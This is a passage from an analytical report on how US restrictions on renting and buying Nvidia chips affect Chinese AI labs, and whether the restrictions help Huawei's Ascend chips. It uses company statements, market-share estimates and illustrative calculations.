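Tencent gave the most detail. According to 卫夕指北's *小微日活3000万* (2026), besides warning that the next Hunyuan might take longer, it said at its November 18 earnings call that it was leaving some computing contracts it had already paid for. Its president, Martin Lau, was more optimistic about the longer term. According to Caixin's summary in *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), he thought the restrictions would slow AI but domestic supply would catch up.

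Lau was mainly optimistic about inference. TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reports that he expected Chinese suppliers to play a growing part in running models and said computing efficiency was improving quickly every year. His colleague James Mitchell said Tencent could already run inference very effectively on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips. Neither executive said when Chinese chips would replace the American ones Tencent uses for training.

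Alibaba warned only that it might scale back its long-term data center target. But Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in Indonesia, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Kok and colleagues report that bankers stopped work on the $480 million loan for the chips ByteDance was to use in Malaysia. Benjamin Ho of Maybank said that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia. He expected new models to arrive much more slowly and thought startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer most, because they would have to rent from their rivals.

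#### What the reactions are worth

These statements are good evidence that the companies expect delays. Executives usually want to reassure investors, but Lau volunteered bad news about a product Tencent is spending heavily on. Moonshot and ByteDance's bankers went further and changed their plans. If American chips made little difference, none of them would have had much reason to say or do these things.

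The statements are much weaker evidence about how long the delays will be. Lau did not say how many months to expect. Chinese companies also have reasons to exaggerate. Complaints might persuade Beijing to let in more H200s or Washington to soften the rule, and a lab whose next model disappoints can blame the chip shortage. Tencent could reduce its delay by taking back some of the chips it rents to customers, a business that grew by more than 30% in the third quarter. Alibaba was talking about a long-term target, which it might have cut for financial reasons anyway.

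Moonshot's deal shows that a large purchase of computing power can make only a small difference to a developer's progress. At about $40,000 each, $150 million would buy 3,750 B300s, equal to roughly 8,600 H100s in FP8. Added to the 20,000 chips that Alibaba reportedly provides, they would have increased Moonshot's compute by 43%. Losing them would set Moonshot back a little under two months if *G* is 12 and a little under three if *G* is 5. The delay could be longer if the deal was for a short rental, since the same money could have covered many more chips. It would be shorter if Moonshot finds chips elsewhere.

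Chinese companies rent roughly one million of the 3.9 million H100-equivalents available to them. Losing the rented chips would set China as a whole back about six weeks if *G* is 12. The delay would grow, because IFP had expected rented capacity to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If Chinese chipmakers add as much in 2027 as in 2026, China would have about 4 million H100-equivalents at home by then. Having 4 million instead of 6.8 million would set it back 2.6 months, or four months if *G* is 5. A lab that trained mostly abroad and lost two-thirds of its compute would fall back by more than five months.

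#### What would measure the delay

An effect of one to three months is hard to detect when the same model is two months behind on one test and eight on another. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. That would be a serious setback compared with Raschka's figures. But CAISI already put V4 eight months behind in April, so by its measure almost nothing would have changed. Detecting a change of one to three months would require running the same test before and after the rule takes full effect.

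Hunyuan's release dates are one simple check. Tencent released a preview of Hy3 in late April and the final version in July, then a preview of Hy4 on August 28 and the final version on November 4. At that pace, a preview of Hy5 would arrive around the end of December. A preview in March would suggest a delay of two or three months, provided the model was as good as the one Tencent would otherwise have released. Tencent could also keep to its schedule by releasing a weaker model, so the model's scores matter as much as its release date.

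Most evidence will come later, because data centers that already served Chinese companies have until about February 17, 2027 to obtain licenses, and a model released this winter will have been trained mostly under the old rules. The first flagship models trained wholly without large rented clusters may not appear until mid-2027. By then, the number of licenses BIS has granted and the price of renting Nvidia chips inside China should show whether labs lost the compute or found it elsewhere.

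Comparing Chinese labs with one another would show the effect of American chips better than tracking the overall gap between Chinese and American models. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their newest models in Southeast Asia, while DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei Ascend chips. If American chips matter as much as their advocates say, losing access to foreign data centers should make Alibaba and ByteDance fall behind Chinese labs that relied less on them. If all of these labs keep pace with the American frontier, Chinese labs can replace rented chips more easily than Lau and Ho expect.

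Other changes could make the results harder to interpret. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China the day after Washington announced the rule, and Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT early in 2027. Ahmed's article also cites a crackdown on distillation. If American companies block Chinese access to their models while Washington cuts off rented chips, either could be the cause of a wider gap in 2027. The gap, measured in months, would also shrink if American labs slowed down, even if Chinese labs moved no faster.

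## Whether denying American chips speeds up Chinese ones

Keeping American chips from Chinese labs also gives those labs a reason to buy more from Huawei. Jensen Huang argues that the extra sales pay for better Ascend chips and the new users help improve the software, so China eventually has more computing power than it would if Nvidia had kept selling. Huawei has clearly gained customers since the controls began, but it is much less clear that China makes more chips as a result, because Huawei already sells all the chips it can produce.

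### Where Nvidia's lost sales went

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen a long way, though the estimates disagree about how far.

| Source | Period | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | About 95% | Not given |
| IDC | 2025 | 55% of cards | About 20% of cards |
| Bernstein | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| Bernstein, forecast | 2026 | About 8% | About 50% |

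IDC counted cards, while Bernstein may have measured revenue. In the fall of 2026, Huawei's Xu said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the data Huawei could collect, but he gave no figures (梁卡尔, 2026, *华为轮值董事长*). Chinese chips together had more than half of the market by July, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

Bernstein's 8% figure for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market may prove too low. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. If $12 billion is half the market, an 8% share would be about $1.9 billion, and Nvidia sold more than that to China in the quarter that ended in October alone.

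Nvidia seems to have lost much more than Huawei gained. Nvidia said its revenue forecast for the quarter ending in July 2025 would have been $8 billion higher without the export restrictions, as Fortune (2025) reported. That is more than Huawei's reported AI chip revenue for the whole year. Huawei's reported revenue may be incomplete, since it comes to only about $9,400 per Ascend made in 2025. But even at $26,000 each, the 800,000 Ascends would have brought in $21 billion, while four such quarters would have cost Nvidia $32 billion.

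Some of the difference probably went to Nvidia by other routes. Chinese companies rented its chips abroad and bought smuggled ones. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards with a combined list price nearly three times Huawei's expected revenue for 2026. The November rule on remote access blocks much of the renting, so it may send more customers to Huawei than the earlier restrictions did.

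### What Huawei can do with the money

If Huawei spent a third of its $4.5 billion in extra revenue on research, that would be $1.5 billion. Nvidia spends that much in about 19 days, based on the $7.05 billion it spent on research and development in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Its six-month research budget of $13.4 billion is larger than all the AI chip revenue Huawei expects in a year. Nvidia also raised its quarterly research spending by 64% in a year when it sold few data center chips to China, so losing those sales has not held it back much.

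The comparison makes Huawei look weaker than it is, because engineers cost less in China and a follower can copy existing solutions. But Huawei has large phone and network businesses, and it did not need Nvidia's customers to begin its research. According to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia's Void in China* (2025), it launched the Ascend line in 2018, four years before the United States restricted AI chip sales to China as a whole. More money now can pay for better circuit designs, packaging and optical links, but it can't buy the ASML lithography machines that SMIC would need to match TSMC.

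### More users and better software

The software part of Huang's argument is stronger. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to the company's work with frontier labs, which push the chips to their limits and find what slows them down. Nvidia then fixes the software and designs the next chip with those problems in mind. Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei, and a shortage of compute gives them a strong reason to. They might also tell Huawei more about their models than secretive American labs tell Nvidia, since they publish much of their work anyway.

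Some of this has begun. Tencent said in September 2025 that it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to domestic hardware, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). DeepSeek's new libraries let programmers use the same Python commands on Ascends and Nvidia's chips, so they have less code to rewrite and debug, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its difficulty selling data center chips in China was helping competitors win customers and developers. The warning matches what Huang was telling Congress, so it is not independent evidence, but Nvidia had a reason to be accurate because companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors.

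Better software adds usable computing power without new factories. Chinese companies had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips at the end of 2026. If feedback from labs raised the utilization of those chips from 30% to 35%, that would be like adding 330,000 H100-equivalents, more than half the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement export controls caused. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design company HiSilicon, said that software had been a greater obstacle than hardware for Ascend two years earlier, and that frontier labs now care less about CUDA. He said new models divide their work so finely that programs written only in PyTorch run inefficiently, so labs are writing large kernels in new languages, which reduces CUDA's advantage. American labs face the same problem, so Huawei would probably have benefited from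 this change even if Nvidia had kept selling in China. Code that runs on both kinds of chip also makes it easier for a lab to go back to Nvidia.

Epoch AI calls the feedback between labs and Huawei "still nascent" and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. Tencent, for example, warned that losing American compute could delay its next Hunyuan model, fourteen months after announcing that its infrastructure was fully adapted to Chinese hardware.

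### Huawei can't fill its orders

The strongest objection to Huang's argument is that Huawei has more orders than chips. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by August 2026 and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200s. When a reporter asked how Huawei would get Chinese labs to train on Ascends, Xu answered that future sales might depend less on promotion than on how many chips Huawei could supply. He expected systems built from the 950DT to reach customers in quantity only around the end of the year.

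Benjamin Ho of Maybank, whom Kok and colleagues interviewed, is the source of both the report that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and the report that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year, so the two are not independent. The 98% probably covers all of SMIC, including lines that make older kinds of chips. If so, it is weak evidence of how busy the lines that make Ascends are. Epoch AI also estimates that memory has limited Ascend production more than SMIC has. DeepSeek's wait may be unusual, because the company reportedly wants at least 160,000 units of a chip that has barely entered production.

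Even without Ho's figures, the evidence for a shortage is good. Prices have risen sharply, and Huawei has no plan for a general expansion abroad because it can't yet meet demand at home. During a shortage, another customer lengthens the queue or raises the price but doesn't increase the number of chips made. Huawei may not keep much of the price increase, since Huxiu attributes it mainly to the rising cost of HBM. For the next year or two, then, Chinese chips won't replace most of the American compute that China loses.

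### What Beijing would do anyway

Selling American chips would slow Huawei only if Beijing let Chinese companies buy them in large numbers. Beijing was already trying to build its own chip industry before the 2022 controls. It set up national chip investment funds in 2014 and 2019, and a third, worth $47 billion, in 2024. ABC News reports that Chinese chipmakers have rushed to become self-sufficient since Washington cut Huawei off from advanced American technology in 2019. In 2020 US sanctions stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

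By 2026 the Chinese government was restricting sales of chips that Washington had approved. Nvidia told investors in August that these restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s it had licenses for. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that in November the company left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. Huawei would therefore have kept most of its protection from American competition even if Washington had approved more chips.

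Past American restrictions may be one reason for Beijing's policy. Xu said that China could not keep being sold a chip one day and refused it the next, and that it should accept somewhat worse chips to end that worry. He has an interest in that conclusion, but American policy on the H20 did reverse twice in 2025. So Huang could be right that the controls helped Huawei but wrong that renewed sales would undo the effect. A Chinese company that expects the next administration, or its own government, to stop the sales again will keep adapting its software to Ascend chips even while it buys from Nvidia.

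### Separating chip bans from controls on tools and memory

The United States restricts China's access to finished AI chips, the machines that make chips, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Banning finished chips increases demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, while restricting machines and memory limits how many Ascends Huawei can make and how good they are. Epoch AI concludes that export controls have made it much harder for Huawei to compete, but its evidence concerns HBM and lithography machines and does not show that keeping Nvidia's chips out of China also holds Huawei back.

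Signs of growth are also hard to attribute to the loss of Nvidia's chips. Besi, a Dutch company, makes machines that bond dies directly to one another. According to Epoch AI, China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Chinese companies may have been investing to replace Nvidia after Washington restricted the H20 in April. But chipmakers that can't get better printing machines also have reason to stack dies, and Huawei's LogicFolding depends on this kind of bonding. The controls on tools could therefore explain Besi's sales even if Nvidia had kept all its Chinese customers.

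Tight controls on chipmaking tools and memory also reduce the benefit that Huawei gets from a ban on Nvidia's chips. If Huawei's suppliers could buy any machine they wanted, they could turn extra demand into extra chips much faster.

### How demand could lead to new factories

Extra demand can't raise output during today's shortage, but it can after several years, because companies decide whether to build factories based on the demand they expect. A plant that opens in 2029 will need customers well into the 2030s. A new production line for Ascends or their memory is a risky investment if Nvidia might be selling far better chips in China by then, but its customers are close to guaranteed if Nvidia can't come back.

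Statements from both sides of the market fit this argument. Xu called on Chinese suppliers to expand faster. He expected supply and demand for AI chips to balance worldwide in about 2029 and somewhat later in China, so a factory begun now would have several years of shortage to sell into. Tencent's executives said in November that the new American restrictions should speed up work on the domestic supply chain, according to STAR Market Daily's *腾讯高管谈最新收紧限制对AI影响* (2026). Tencent would have preferred the American chips, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate this benefit, although praising domestic suppliers is politically convenient in China.

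But Chinese suppliers may have had enough reason to build without an American ban. Liao expects six or seven Chinese labs to be working on frontier models within two years, and says each needs a cluster of around 200,000 chips. Those clusters alone would take 1.2 million to 1.4 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei makes in 2026. Beijing's own import restrictions also guarantee Huawei a market. An American ban would therefore increase investment most if suppliers feared that Beijing might let Nvidia back in. Nobody has yet shown that a particular Chinese factory exists because of an American ban on finished chips.

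### Compute lost now and capacity gained later

A simple calculation shows how large the effect on factories would have to be. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that the United States withholds the same amount of compute, *A*, in each year from 2027 to 2030. Chinese output does not change in 2027 or 2028, because new factories take time. In 2029 and 2030 it is higher by a fraction *k* than it would have been with American sales. China then has more compute in total at the end of 2030 if

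*k* × (Chinese output in 2029 and 2030 with American sales) > 4 × *A*.

Chinese chipmakers made about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to the earlier estimate based on Epoch AI's figures. The table shows how much denying China American chips would have to raise their output in 2029 and 2030 for China to end up better off than if it could buy them.

| American compute withheld each year (H100-equivalents) | Chinese output grows 25% a year | Grows 50% a year | Doubles every year |
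|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 890,000 | 74% | 38% | 13% |
| 3 million | 248% | 129% | 45% |

The top row shows Nvidia's H200 sales continuing at their pace in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The middle row shows the largest sale that the January 2026 rule was estimated to allow, repeated every year, and the bottom row shows McGuire's scenario repeated every year.

Growth of 25% a year gives 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Epoch AI's figures imply about the same number if Huawei has no foreign HBM but keeps making the 950PR, and other companies still supply a fifth of the total. Doubling every year gives 17.6 million in 2030, near the top of Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic range for Huawei alone.

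In the middle case in the table, Chinese output grows 50% a year, and Chinese companies would make 3.7 million H100-equivalents in 2029 and 5.6 million in 2030, or 9.3 million together. Withholding 890,000 H100-equivalents of American chips a year would leave China with 3.6 million fewer over four years. To make up for that, denial would have to raise Chinese output by 38% in both 2029 and 2030, which seems unlikely when Beijing is already protecting Huawei and Huawei's suppliers can't buy the best machines.

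If denial raised later output by 10%, China would gain by 2030 only in the top right corner, where American sales are small and Chinese production doubles every year. Even that case supports Huang's argument less than it seems to, because the smaller the American sales, the less their absence should matter to a company deciding whether to build a factory.

Chinese chip output would have to be higher still if Chinese companies lost the chips they rent. IFP had expected them to be renting 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If that amount would otherwise have stayed the same until 2030, losing it would require Chinese output in 2029 and 2030 to be another 30% higher in the case with 50% growth.

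The calculation favors denial by leaving out the aging of chips, because an H200 sold in 2027 will be of little use for frontier training by the early 2030s. It also assumes American sales stay the same each year. If the United States let Nvidia sell newer chips to China as they came out, the compute lost through denial would grow.

Over ten years the balance could shift, because a factory keeps producing long after the chips that China missed have become obsolete. Denial would then give China more chips in a given year if it added more to Chinese output than American companies would have sold that year. If Chinese output grew by 50% a year and American sales stayed at 890,000 H100-equivalents a year, denial would have to raise output by 16% in 2030 but by only 7% in 2032. If American sales also grew by 50% a year from 2030, the requirement would stay at 16%. Chinese labs would still have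 had less compute in the years before the new factories opened.
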